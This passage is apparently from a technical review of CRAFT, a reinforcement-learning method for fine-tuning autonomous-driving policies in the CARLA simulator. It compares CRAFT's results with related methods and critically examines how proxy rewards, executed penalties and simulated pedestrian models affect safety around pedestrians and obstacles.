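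Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. To estimate an average from a few samples that each take a lot of computation, they subtract a related quantity from each sample and add back its known average. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states two requirements: the quantity must correlate with the target, and its average must be known exactly or easy to estimate precisely. CRAFT meets the second requirement because its list of candidates is finite, so the program can compute the average by summing over all of them. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) describes Q-Prop, an algorithm older than CRAFT that uses a learned value estimate as a control variate but requires considerable computation.

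Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, worked out a version for robots with an expensive and a cheap simulator. For each expensive run, they start the cheap simulator from the same state and use the same random numbers to choose actions, which makes the two runs similar. Many further cheap runs provide the average. If $X^{\text{high}}$ and $X^{\text{low}}$ are the contributions of two paired runs to the training objective and $\mu^{\text{low}}$ is the cheap average, the estimate is

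$$Z = X^{\text{high}} + c\,(X^{\text{low}} - \mu^{\text{low}})$$

The term in brackets averages zero, so the low-fidelity simulator's errors don't bias the result. With the best coefficient $c$, the variance is $1 - \rho^2$ times that of the high-fidelity runs alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs. A correlation of −0.8 reduces the variance as much as one of +0.8, because the coefficient changes sign. In one experiment, the method still worked when the low-fidelity simulator's reward was the exact negative of the real one.

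Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* that straightforward adaptations of this method to PPO could increase the variance by orders of magnitude, because the paired runs drift apart and a coefficient $c$ fitted to few samples can be badly wrong. They restart the low-fidelity runs from recorded states at regular intervals, which keeps the correlation high but can introduce some bias. If the estimate looks unreliable, the program sets $c$ to zero and trains on the high-fidelity data alone.

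On their hardest simulated walking task, with the smallest amount of expensive data, this method matched PPO trained on 16 times as much. They also trained a real robot arm with only four episodes per update. On the arm, the correlation between the two environments was 0.17 when comparing single time steps, because events such as grasping happened at different moments, and about 0.6 when comparing whole episodes. These correlations would reduce variance by 3% and 36%, respectively.

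Neither paper covers driving, but the arm's timing problem would arise there too, since a car might reach a junction half a second earlier in one simulator than in the other. CRAFT already simulates the executed plan from the recorded state, so it has much of what a proper control variate requires, but it would still need an estimate of the real advantage and a fitted coefficient.

### Results on three policies

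Chen and colleagues apply CRAFT to three policies trained by imitation. HiP-AD chooses among 48 combinations of path and speed. MindDrive uses a language model to make a high-level decision about speed, and a separate part then draws the path. The third is a variant of SparseDriveV2 that chooses among 512 ready-made trajectories. These are the Driving Scores, with the number of successful routes out of 220 in brackets, calculated from the reported percentages:

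| Training | HiP-AD | MindDrive | SparseDriveV2 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.46 (118) | 62.60 (89) | 66.43 (100) |
| REINFORCE++ | 74.82 (121) | 63.68 (91) | 66.60 (102) |
| PPO | 73.58 (117) | 64.61 (94) | 67.44 (108) |
| GRPO on the proxy | 75.27 (123) | 65.12 (95) | 68.40 (106) |
| CRAFT | 75.79 (124) | 67.45 (102) | 71.10 (111) |

PPO and REINFORCE++, a simpler method without a value function, learn only from executed driving in CARLA, while GRPO learns only from the two-second simulations. CRAFT has the highest Driving Score and Success Rate for all three policies. It succeeds on one more route than GRPO with HiP-AD, seven more with MindDrive and five more with SparseDriveV2. With SparseDriveV2, PPO comes closest to CRAFT on Success Rate, succeeding on three fewer routes.

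The results come from single runs. Chen and colleagues justify this by testing other policies with three random seeds each. The Driving Scores of the camera-based policies had standard deviations of 0.43 to 0.67. If that also applies here, the difference between two tests has a standard deviation of up to about 0.9. CRAFT's lead of 0.52 over GRPO on HiP-AD is well below that, while its leads of 2.33 and 2.70 on the other policies are too large for test noise alone to explain. But these repeats only measure how much the score varies when the same policy is tested again. Repeating the training could produce different policies, and the paper doesn't report how different.

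Merging success fell from 46.3% to 40.0% for HiP-AD and from 43.8% to 40.0% for SparseDriveV2, or about five and three routes out of 80. It rose from 26.3% to 37.5% for MindDrive. Emergency braking improved in all three policies, by about four to seven routes out of 60. If a penalty for infractions makes a policy more hesitant, it might improve braking but worsen merging. But GRPO alone also lowered merging success for HiP-AD and SparseDriveV2, so the proxy may have caused part of the decline.

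CRAFT improved HiP-AD, the strongest of the three starting policies, by only 2.33 points, half as much as the other two. The standard version of SparseDriveV2 has a published Driving Score of 89.15, far above the 66.43 of the variant used with CRAFT, so it is unclear how much CRAFT would improve a leading policy.

Published scores may differ partly because the test protocols differ. Chen and colleagues changed the Bench2Drive protocol to end a route at the first collision, shorten the time limits and repair several faulty scenarios, including one with an invisible stop sign. These changes more than tripled testing speed. They hardly affected UniAD's Driving Score but lowered PlanT v2's from 92.40 to 84.61. PlanT v2 is a planner with perfect knowledge of its surroundings. The scores in the table can be compared with each other because every method was tested under the same protocol, but they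 can't be compared with official Bench2Drive results.

CRAFT trains only the parts of a policy that choose between plans. In HiP-AD and SparseDriveV2, the trained part is the last layer, which assigns probabilities to the candidate plans. In MindDrive, it is a small add-on to the language model. The parts that process images and detect road users stay fixed, so training can teach a policy to prefer braking if braking is among its candidates, but it can't add a missing manoeuvre or improve how the policy recognises objects. The "real" feedback comes entirely from the CARLA simulator, so the results provide no evidence about driving on real roads.

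The project page shows 24 selected pairs of videos from before and after training, and CRAFT scores 100 in every one. Over all 220 routes, the trained policies failed between 44% and 54% of the time.

### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues added the parts of CRAFT one at a time to the SparseDriveV2 variant:

| Training | Driving Score | Route completion | Success Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
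| Imitation only | 66.43 | 77.53 | 45.45% |
| With the teacher | 66.49 | 76.65 | 46.36% |
| With the proxy as well | 68.40 | 78.28 | 48.18% |
| With the executed penalty as well | 71.10 | 80.01 | 50.45% |

The teacher alone changes almost nothing, which is expected because it starts as a copy of the policy. The proxy adds 1.91 points, and the sparse executed penalty adds another 2.70. The penalty contributed more than the proxy in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues describe the proxy as the primary signal.

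The experiment doesn't include a version with the teacher and the executed penalty but no proxy. PPO and REINFORCE++ can't substitute for it, because they use a different reward that includes progress. So the experiment shows that adding the penalty to the proxy helps, but not that the proxy is necessary. The row with the proxy also has exactly the same scores as the GRPO baseline, which uses the same teacher. The two are probably the same run, so they aren't independent evidence.

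The benefit shrank when the training and test scenarios differed. Training and testing on Bench2Drive raised the Driving Score by 4.67 points. Training on another scenario set, LEAD, raised the Bench2Drive score by only 0.58 points, with two more successful routes and slightly lower route completion. Training on Bench2Drive and testing on the much longer routes of Longest6 v2 raised the score by 2.18 points but produced no additional successful routes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy becomes more conservative in unfamiliar scenarios.

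### More data

Chen and colleagues also trained with increasing amounts of Bench2Drive data. Only CRAFT kept improving. The gains from PPO and REINFORCE++ levelled off, and GRPO improved only a little before getting worse.

GRPO's decline is consistent with over-optimization of the proxy. The policy may, for example, have learned to exploit the proxy's possible preference for fast plans that crash. The executed penalty can counter this because it penalizes any plan that leads to a collision, however high its proxy score. Chen and colleagues also attribute the decline to proxy bias, but they don't report whether the proxy score kept rising as the driving got worse. Training instability could also explain the decline, and single training runs can't rule it out.

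The result for PPO and REINFORCE++ is even less general. A full training run in this study takes six to ten hours on eight GPUs, and closed-loop reinforcement learning often needs far more driving than a run of that length provides. *CLEAR* (2026) applied closed-loop reinforcement learning at a larger scale to policies built on vision-language models. It substantially improved all metrics on Longest6 v2, where the imitation-trained policies had failed every route. *CLEAR* also reports the best scores in its comparison on Bench2Drive. Executed feedback alone may therefore be slow to help but still produce strong policies with enough training.

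### CRAFT in another simulator

The closest thing to an independent replication comes from Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*. They adapted CRAFT as a baseline for their own method, with three training runs each. Their starting policy had learned by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive the vehicles in a scene and learn from their encounters. They also adapted the method that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlannerRFT*, developed for fine-tuning diffusion planners. The tests used 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction and 1,000 random scenes, with eight kinds of traffic. These are the average scores out of 100 with the standard deviation between runs:

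| Training | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.53 | 66.80 |
| More self-play with PPO | 58.69 ± 0.06 | 68.20 ± 0.13 |
| *PlannerRFT*, adapted | 58.57 ± 0.37 | 67.90 ± 0.12 |
| CRAFT, adapted | 58.65 ± 0.84 | 67.53 ± 0.21 |
| *CounterPlay* | 66.61 ± 0.14 | 75.94 ± 0.70 |

CRAFT brought no measurable improvement in the interactive scenes and did slightly worse than continuing PPO in the random scenes. This counts against the claim that CRAFT is a general method for closed-loop post-training.

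It is much weaker evidence about CRAFT's results in CARLA. CRAFT is meant for policies trained by imitation, but the starting policy had already trained in closed loop for 100 billion steps. Its most common failure in the interactive scenes was running out of time (23.1%), while it caused collisions in only 3.8%, and a penalty for infractions does little to correct a car that waits too long. The adaptation was also made by a competing team, whose priority was its own method.

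*CounterPlay* executes the alternatives instead of relying on the proxy's prediction of the future. When the policy fails, the program returns to a stored state 5 to 60 decisions earlier, shortly before the policy's estimate of success dropped. From there, the same policy tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other vehicles react. A retry counts only if it finishes the task without a collision and causes no new or earlier accident for anyone else. It must then succeed again with different random numbers before the policy learns to imitate it.

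About 41% of these searches found a usable retry, and 88% of those passed the second test. After training, the policy solved 45.9% of the interactive scenes in which it had previously run out of time, compared with 4.9% after more self-play. A variable starting point gave a score of 66.61, compared with 65.21 for going back a fixed 30 decisions and 62.83 for going back 10. Ten decisions cover only one second, so going back 30 may give the policy a better chance to avoid the problem altogether. The two-second simulations in CRAFT always start from the current state, so they can't give the policy that earlier chance.

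Executing the alternatives used 27% of the training budget. That is practical in a fast simulator, but a camera policy would require rendering images until each retry ends.

### RAD-2 and other divisions of labour

In *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion planner called the generator proposes 32 plans, and a learned scorer called the discriminator picks one. The scorer learns from what happens after the car follows its choices, instead of from rule-based labels.

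The program runs groups of four drives from the same starting point and applies GRPO to their rewards. Each drive's safety reward depends on its most dangerous moment, measured by time to collision, so a near miss isn't averaged away. An efficiency reward is highest when the car covers 5% to 10% more distance than the human driver. The car keeps each chosen plan for eight steps, because constant switching would make it hard to tell which choice led to the outcome.

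The generator learns from the same drives, but only about speed. If a collision is near, the program shortens the distance the plan covers but keeps its shape. If the car has fallen behind and the way is clear, it lengthens the distance. The generator then imitates the adjusted plans. Like the auxiliary objectives in the earlier *RAD*, these adjustments add hand-written knowledge about how to respond to danger.

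To keep the computation for all this driving manageable, Gao and colleagues reuse the internal bird's-eye view that the policy computed from the recorded images, shifting and rotating it to match the simulated car's position instead of rendering new images. This works only for policies with such an internal view, and other road users still follow their recorded paths.

They tested collisions in 512 risky scenes and progress in another 512. The last column is the share of the second set in which the car covered the full distance:

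| Trained on executed driving | Collision rate | Full distance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part (imitation only) | 0.533 | 0.516 |
| Generator | 0.287 | 0.391 |
| Generator, with further imitation | 0.403 | 0.527 |
| Scorer | 0.337 | 0.728 |
| Both, with further imitation | 0.234 | 0.736 |

In *RAD-2*, training the generator alone reduced collisions but also reduced progress, and further imitation undid much of the safety gain. Training the scorer alone improved both measures, but left about 53 more collisions in the 512 scenes than training both parts. CRAFT likewise changes only how a policy ranks its plans, so it might also benefit from improving the plans themselves.

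The headline 56% reduction comes from the same kind of simulation that the policy trained in. In 256 scenes rendered with Gaussian splatting, *RAD-2* had a collision rate of 0.250, compared with 0.281 for *RAD*, a difference of about eight scenes. Some of the design choices may also reflect chance. The collision rate was 0.313 with groups of two drives, 0.234 with groups of four and 0.291 with groups of eight, and there is no obvious reason for eight to be so much worse than four.

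Other hybrids keep the lightweight simulation separate from the compute-heavy one. In *OPTED*, Da Col and colleagues use the compute-heavy simulator, which renders images, only to find the states in which the camera policy needs its teacher's advice. Crashes there don't enter the training signal as penalties, so the method can't count them twice, but it also can't use them to correct the teacher. In *PerlAD*, Gao and colleagues try to improve the proxy directly by predicting how traffic reacts. This reduces the error in the proxy itself and needs no executed penalty during training, but nothing corrects errors in the predicted reactions.

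## Whether pedestrians and obstacles need grounded correction

Chen and colleagues argue that a policy most needs executed feedback around pedestrians and obstacles. They report that CRAFT's largest gains came in interacting with vulnerable road users, avoiding obstacles and turning at intersections, though their evidence for which gains were largest is a radar chart without numbers. They reason that a proxy score is less likely to capture these skills because the skills depend heavily on how others respond to the car, and they call grounded correction essential for safety-critical events.

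The argument for grounded correction is that dangerous encounters are rare, that they depend on how the car and the other road user react to each other, and that estimated futures misjudge them. They are rare, but that doesn't favour executed feedback, because a policy that learns from crashes gets almost no information from the many drives without one. A program can score every plan in any scene that someone builds. Rarity is therefore a reason to build more pedestrian scenes, whichever signal the policy trains on. The case for correction has to rest on reactions and on errors in the estimated future, and a parked van differs from a pedestrian in both respects.

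### Obstacles that stay where they are

A parked van doesn't react to the car, so a simulation needs only the van's position and outline and a reasonable model of how the car follows a plan to work out whether the plan hits the van. CRAFT's two-second simulation starts from the positions of surrounding objects in CARLA, so it should be nearly accurate for a stationary obstacle.

Passing the van can still go wrong after the simulation ends. At 8 m/s, the car covers 16 m in the two simulated seconds. If it starts to pull out 15 m behind the van, the simulation stops as the car draws level, so an oncoming car that arrives a second later doesn't affect the score. The oncoming driver may also react. A longer simulation with better models of other vehicles would reduce both problems without an executed penalty.

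CRAFT's results by driving skill allow a rough test. Among Bench2Drive's five skills, overtaking comes closest to passing obstacles and emergency braking comes closest to conflicts with pedestrians, though neither isolates them. The table adds up the successful routes of all three policies, with counts that follow from the reported percentages:

| Training | Emergency braking (180 routes) | Overtaking (135 routes) |
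|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 102 | 65 |
| REINFORCE++ | 106 | 74 |
| PPO | 111 | 71 |
| GRPO on the proxy | 111 | 75 |
| CRAFT | 119 | 76 |

In overtaking, the proxy alone accounts for ten of the eleven additional successes. MindDrive had 23 successes before training, 26 with GRPO and 23 with CRAFT, so the executed penalty cancelled the proxy's gain. In emergency braking, the proxy adds nine successes and the executed penalty adds another eight. These results fit the idea that stationary obstacles need little correction and moving people need more.

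The pattern is only suggestive. When Chen and colleagues tested other camera policies three times each, the standard deviation was up to 2.9 percentage points for emergency braking and up to 6.7 for overtaking. If the results here vary as much, the eight additional braking successes are about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two results. The variation in overtaking is large enough to hide a real benefit of several routes.

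Two methods that use no penalties from executed driving also did well at getting past obstacles. Ren and colleagues' takeover-trained scorer raised the success rate for passing obstacles by about ten percentage points. The *PerlAD* policy, which Gao and colleagues trained with two-second simulations instead of driving in CARLA, succeeded on 34 of the 45 overtaking routes. Raw2Drive, which was trained in CARLA, succeeded on 23.

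### A pedestrian who stops in the simulation

In CRAFT's simulation, nearby road users hold their current action for a short time, then release the throttle and brake. This rule is crude but harmless in many situations when applied to vehicles in traffic, whereas it can remove the danger from a simulated encounter with a pedestrian altogether.

Suppose a pedestrian is 2.5 m from the strip of road that the car will cover and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, reaching it after 1.8 s. The car, driving at 12 m/s, reaches the same point after 1.9 s. If the simulation makes the pedestrian stop after one second, the pedestrian has walked 1.4 m and stays 1.1 m short of the strip.

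Under CRAFT's published reward, a plan that makes the maximum progress throughout earns about 133 points, and hitting someone at speed after 1.9 s costs about 41. The table compares driving on with slowing by 10% and with braking hard enough to make only a third of the progress:

| Simulated pedestrian | Drive on | Slow by 10% | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after one second | 133 | 120 | 44 |
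| Keeps walking | 92 | 120 | 44 |

With the stopping pedestrian, the proxy gives its highest score to driving on, although this would end in a collision in CARLA. With the walking pedestrian, braking hard scores lowest even though the simulation reproduces the person's motion exactly. Slowing by 10% delays the impact to 2.1 s, just after the simulation ends, so the collision isn't penalised. To favour braking, this proxy would need a longer horizon or a heavier collision penalty as well as a better pedestrian model.

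The program scores the candidates again at every decision, so the error mostly delays braking rather than preventing it. In the simulation, a pedestrian who stops after one second reaches the car's path only if they start within 1.4 m of it. The real pedestrian gets that close after 0.8 s. By then the car has covered another 9.4 m, and the deceleration it needs to stop in time has risen from 3.2 to 5.4 m/s².

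Chen and colleagues don't state whether CRAFT treats pedestrians this way. Their appendix describes the other road users in terms of throttle, brakes, vehicle outlines and a bicycle model, none of which fits a person on foot. If the simulation leaves pedestrians out, driving on also scores 133. They also give no length for the initial period, so the one second in this example is an assumption.

The executed penalty would not repair this error directly. In the case of the stopping pedestrian, the three plans have advantages of +0.87, +0.53 and −1.40. If the car drives on and hits the pedestrian, the penalty lowers the advantage of driving on from +0.87 to +0.56, which is still the highest of the three. After weighting, CRAFT never subtracts more than 0.5 for one decision. The advantages will differ in a real group, which can contain hundreds of plans, but the limit stays the same. The penalty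 can therefore change a close decision but cannot reverse a strong, mistaken preference in the proxy.

### What CRAFT's pedestrian results show

Chen and colleagues show one example of a pedestrian crossing, using the SparseDriveV2 variant. Before reinforcement learning, the policy gives most of the probability to accelerating through a left turn, and PPO and REINFORCE++ hardly change this. GRPO moves some of the probability to plans that allow braking. CRAFT makes braking the most probable choice, though acceleration remains possible.

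They interpret GRPO's partial shift as a sign of bias in the proxy. The shift also suggests that the proxy already somewhat favoured braking, which would make this a close decision that a small penalty can change. The scene is a single selected moment, so it can't show how often this happens.

The emergency-braking results for the same policy are consistent with the illustration. The policy succeeded on 34 of 60 routes (56.7%) with imitation only, 37 (61.7%) with GRPO and 41 (68.3%) with CRAFT. PPO, which learns only from executed driving, also succeeded on 37. For each of the other two policies, CRAFT succeeded on two more routes than GRPO.

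These routes don't seem to require anything that a policy can learn only by trial and error. PDM-Lite, which is rule-based and is given everyone's true position, succeeded on 98.9% of them under the same protocol. The trained policies may fail partly because their image processing, which CRAFT doesn't retrain, doesn't detect the danger.

One could test the claim directly by changing only the simulated pedestrians, for example by letting them keep walking, and measuring how much the executed penalty still adds. If the penalty added much less than before, the proxy's model of other road users was the main problem, and improving that model would be an alternative to correction. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

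*PerlAD* provides some evidence that a better proxy can help considerably. Its policy trained partly with predicted reactions and never received a penalty from CARLA, yet it succeeded on 68.3% of the emergency-braking routes, compared with 60.0% for Raw2Drive. CRAFT also scored 68.3%, but its tests used a modified protocol, so the match means little.

Gao and colleagues also tested their policy on DOS (Driving in Occlusion Simulation), a benchmark of situations in which something blocks the car's view. The policy's average Driving Score was 86.83, and the next-best policy scored 78.02. The gap was larger in scenes with parked cars, at 87.71 against 67.77. However, they report prediction accuracy only for vehicles. The good results could come from accurate predictions of how pedestrians move or from the large penalty for hitting them in *PerlAD*'s simulation.

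### Building the missing scenes

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, dealt with the rarity of dangerous scenes by building them. In 140 nuScenes scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting, they placed a parked vehicle beside the road and made a pedestrian walk out from behind it. A rule-based expert drove through each scene, and the policies learned to imitate its path, without using a reward. After each round, the team measured which levels of difficulty still caused the most failures and generated more scenes at those levels.

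The expert slows to 4 m/s before it reaches the parked vehicle, whether or not anyone appears. When a pedestrian becomes visible, it keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.5 s and then brakes to stop 1 m short. If the pedestrian appears $d$ seconds before a collision, the car is $4d$ metres away. It uses 2 m to react and keeps 1 m as a margin, so the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{4^2}{2\,(4d - 3)} = \frac{8}{4d-3}\ \text{m/s}^2$$

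In these scenes $d$ ranges from 1.1 to 2 s, which requires between 5.7 and 1.6 m/s².

The formula also shows why it matters so much to slow down before a pedestrian appears. If the pedestrian appears 6 m ahead, a car at 4 m/s has to brake at 2.7 m/s². A car at 8 m/s uses 4 m to react and has 1 m left for braking, which would take 32 m/s², several times what tyres can provide. The faster car can't stop in time, however well the policy has learned to brake.

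One of the policies was a version of ReCogDrive trained on nuScenes. Luo and colleagues checked its plans from half a second before the pedestrian appeared until the expert had nearly stopped. In held-out test scenes, the share of plans that avoided the pedestrian rose from 0.390 to 0.765 over five rounds of training. For AutoVLA, another policy built on a vision-language model, the share rose from 0.261 to 0.579. The choice of test scenes can't explain gains this large, since the 95% intervals for ReCogDrive are 0.358 to 0.426 before training and 0.724 to 0.805 after.

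ReCogDrive improved mostly by slowing down early. Its planned speed near the parked vehicle was low enough in 63% of checks, up from 30%. To measure braking on sight, Luo and colleagues compared its plans for the same moment with and without the pedestrian. The plan with the pedestrian was at least a metre shorter in only 18.5% of scenes, up from 4.5%. This check uses the first frame where the pedestrian is visible, so it misses slightly later reactions. Even so, the policy apparently learned caution near parked vehicles much better than braking for a visible pedestrian.

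The study shows that a policy can improve substantially around pedestrians without ever receiving a penalty for hitting one. It doesn't compare expert labels with a reward, so it can't show which would have worked better.

### Braking without a reason

A policy can avoid pedestrians by braking near every parked vehicle. To discourage this, Luo and colleagues paired each pedestrian scene with a control scene that had the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The expert also slows down in the control scene but then drives on.

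Leaving the control scenes out of ReCogDrive's training raised the collision-free share to 0.944, compared with 0.751 for the full method with the same amount of training. But the policy had become safer by braking indiscriminately. In the test scenes without a pedestrian, its plans covered only 22% of the expert's distance, down from 67%, and its response to a visible pedestrian fell from 16.5% to 3.5%.

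The unnecessary-braking rate, which should catch this failure, rose only from 0.003 to 0.050, well within the 0.10 allowed by the rule for selecting a policy. The rate counts a plan only if its first half-second is at least 1 m/s slower than the expert, who is already driving slowly at this point. Progress in the control scenes shows the problem much more clearly. Even with control scenes in training, ReCogDrive's progress fell from 0.884 to 0.733 over the five rounds, so some of its improvement also came from general caution.

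LAW, a policy that predicts how the scene will develop, is an extreme case. Before the additional training, 96.7% of its plans avoided the pedestrian because the policy barely moved, covering 11% of the expert's distance in the control scenes. After five rounds, its collision-free share had fallen to 79.1%, but it covered 87% of the distance. By collision rate alone, the training would seem to have made LAW worse.

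Penalties from executed driving can also encourage unnecessary braking, because a car that brakes everywhere has few collisions. A car that stalls completely fails Bench2Drive's emergency-braking routes, since it has to finish them. But each of these routes contains a hazard, and there are no matching routes without one. CRAFT's higher success on them therefore doesn't show whether the policies also brake more often for people who stay on the pavement.

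### Closed-loop training without a reward

Luo and colleagues also let the policies drive through 163 of the test scenes. They then added two rounds of DAgger-like training, with labels from the same rule-based expert. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates. A passage is safe if the car gets past the crossing point without a collision, a large deviation from its route or any other event that ends the drive.

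| Stage | ReCogDrive: pedestrian collisions | ReCogDrive: safe passages | AutoVLA: pedestrian collisions | AutoVLA: safe passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71 | 25 | 58 | 97 |
| After training on the expert's drives | 16 | 70 | 122 | 37 |
| After two closed-loop rounds | 8 | 140 | 20 | 128 |

AutoVLA's collisions more than doubled after the training that had improved its plans in the open-loop test. Luo and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but an increase this large is strong evidence against judging pedestrian safety by plans alone. ReCogDrive's collisions fell sharply even without closed-loop training, but in 77 of its 163 drives it neither hit the pedestrian nor got past safely. The closed-loop rounds removed most of these failures.

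These results support part of the argument for grounded correction. Both policies, especially AutoVLA, needed training on the states they reached by driving. But that correction came from expert labels, and the training didn't penalize collisions in the simulator. CRAFT's proxy already scores plans in the states the policy visits, so the results don't show that such a proxy also needs a penalty based on executed driving.

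Training on executed driving can also overfit a policy to how a simulator executes plans. Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive on a full-size Ford van without further training. In an empty car park, a rope pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. Each version controlled the van's speed in five such trials, and a trial counted as safe if the safety driver didn't have to brake. The speeds are medians.

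| Version | Safe passages | Speed when the dummy appeared | Further reduction in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 0.96 m/s |
| After training on the expert's drives | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 1.71 m/s |
| After two closed-loop rounds | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 0.77 m/s |

The improvement from one safe passage to four is encouraging but uncertain. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear in about 21% of such comparisons. The trials may also have differed in difficulty, because the reported speeds and times suggest that the dummy appeared about 10 m ahead of the better version and less than 8 m ahead of the original.

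The version trained with the closed-loop rounds was the best in the simulator but made only two safe passages on the van. Luo and colleagues suggest that the simulator is responsible. It executes only the first point of each plan, half a second ahead, before getting a new plan, so training focused on that point rather than the later ones. On the van, computing a plan took about 0.8 s, which probably made the later points more important. On images recorded from the van, the share of plans that avoided the dummy fell from 98.9% before the closed-loop rounds to 64.5% after them.

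### Pedestrians who follow a script

In all these scenes, the pedestrian walks in a straight line at constant speed whatever the car does. The median pedestrian speed in the test set is 2.8 m/s, which is closer to running than walking. Driving against such a pedestrian can still correct many errors, such as a car arriving half a second too early, a controller braking less than the plan requires, or a policy failing to detect the person in its images. It can't correct a wrong estimate of how people react to the car.

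Suppose that driving on without slowing gains a reward of $g$, a collision costs $c$, and the pedestrian gives way with probability $q$. Driving on has the higher expected reward than waiting if

$$g > (1-q)\,c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q > 1 - \frac{g}{c}$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $c = 10$, driving on is worthwhile only if pedestrians give way more than 95% of the time. If simulated pedestrians give way 99% of the time and real ones only 90%, training favours driving on, even though on a real road it would gain 0.5 and lose 1.0 on average. More simulated drives would make the 99% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 90%.

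A simulated pedestrian who never gives way causes the opposite error. The policy learns to wait for anyone who might step out, including people who are waiting for the car to pass. The quality of grounded correction therefore depends on how realistically the simulated people behave, and the pedestrian models in common use are simple.

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) reports that CARLA's default pedestrians follow a feasible path and avoid nearby objects, but don't decide when to cross or predict how vehicles will move. CRAFT's executed penalties come from CARLA, so those involving pedestrians reflect either this behaviour or a scenario's script. They record collisions that actually happen in the simulator, but they don't show when a real person would stop.

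Other training environments have similar limits. According to *Free Energy-Inspired Cognitive Risk Integration for AV Navigation in Pedestrian-Rich Environments* (2025), some let pedestrians walk at constant speed and others replay recorded paths. Models trained on pedestrian data without vehicles can reproduce how people avoid each other but not how they respond to a car. The paper adds physical risk and the pedestrian's uncertainty to the social force model, which treats pedestrians as if forces pushed them towards their goal and away from other people and objects.

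Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, point out that models based on theories of human behaviour mostly cover a single decision, whether to cross one lane. Models learned from data can handle more complex traffic but have too few dangerous encounters to learn from. The same rarity makes driving policies difficult to train, but a simulator can't supply the encounters missing from pedestrian models unless it already has realistic pedestrians.

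One approach trains simulated pedestrians to cross several lanes in heavy traffic and in front of dangerous drivers. It limits their perception, reasoning and movement, so they have to decide with incomplete information, as people do. A driving policy could then encounter a pedestrian who misjudges the car's speed or notices the car too late. Any benefit to the policy depends on whether the simulated pedestrians make these mistakes about as often as real ones.

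Learned pedestrian models have been validated against real encounters, but only for part of the behaviour that matters. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) compares a learned pedestrian model with 411 dangerous events from Argoverse 2, a set of recorded drives. Real pedestrians near automated vehicles mostly reacted within 0.4 to 0.8 s, and the model's reaction times did not differ from theirs by a statistically significant amount. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.6 to 1.1 m in that time, so the delay affects whether they stop before reaching the car's path. But a model can match these delays and still be wrong about how often people give way, the probability $q$ in the example above.

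Human takeovers avoid the problem of simulated people during data collection, because the pedestrians around the car are real. Ren and colleagues show one rebuilt scene in which a pedestrian enters the car's path. The deployed policy braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. The policy retrained with targets from their scorer braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², and slowed almost to a stop. The pedestrian in this test repeated a recorded movement, so the test doesn't show how a real person would have responded.
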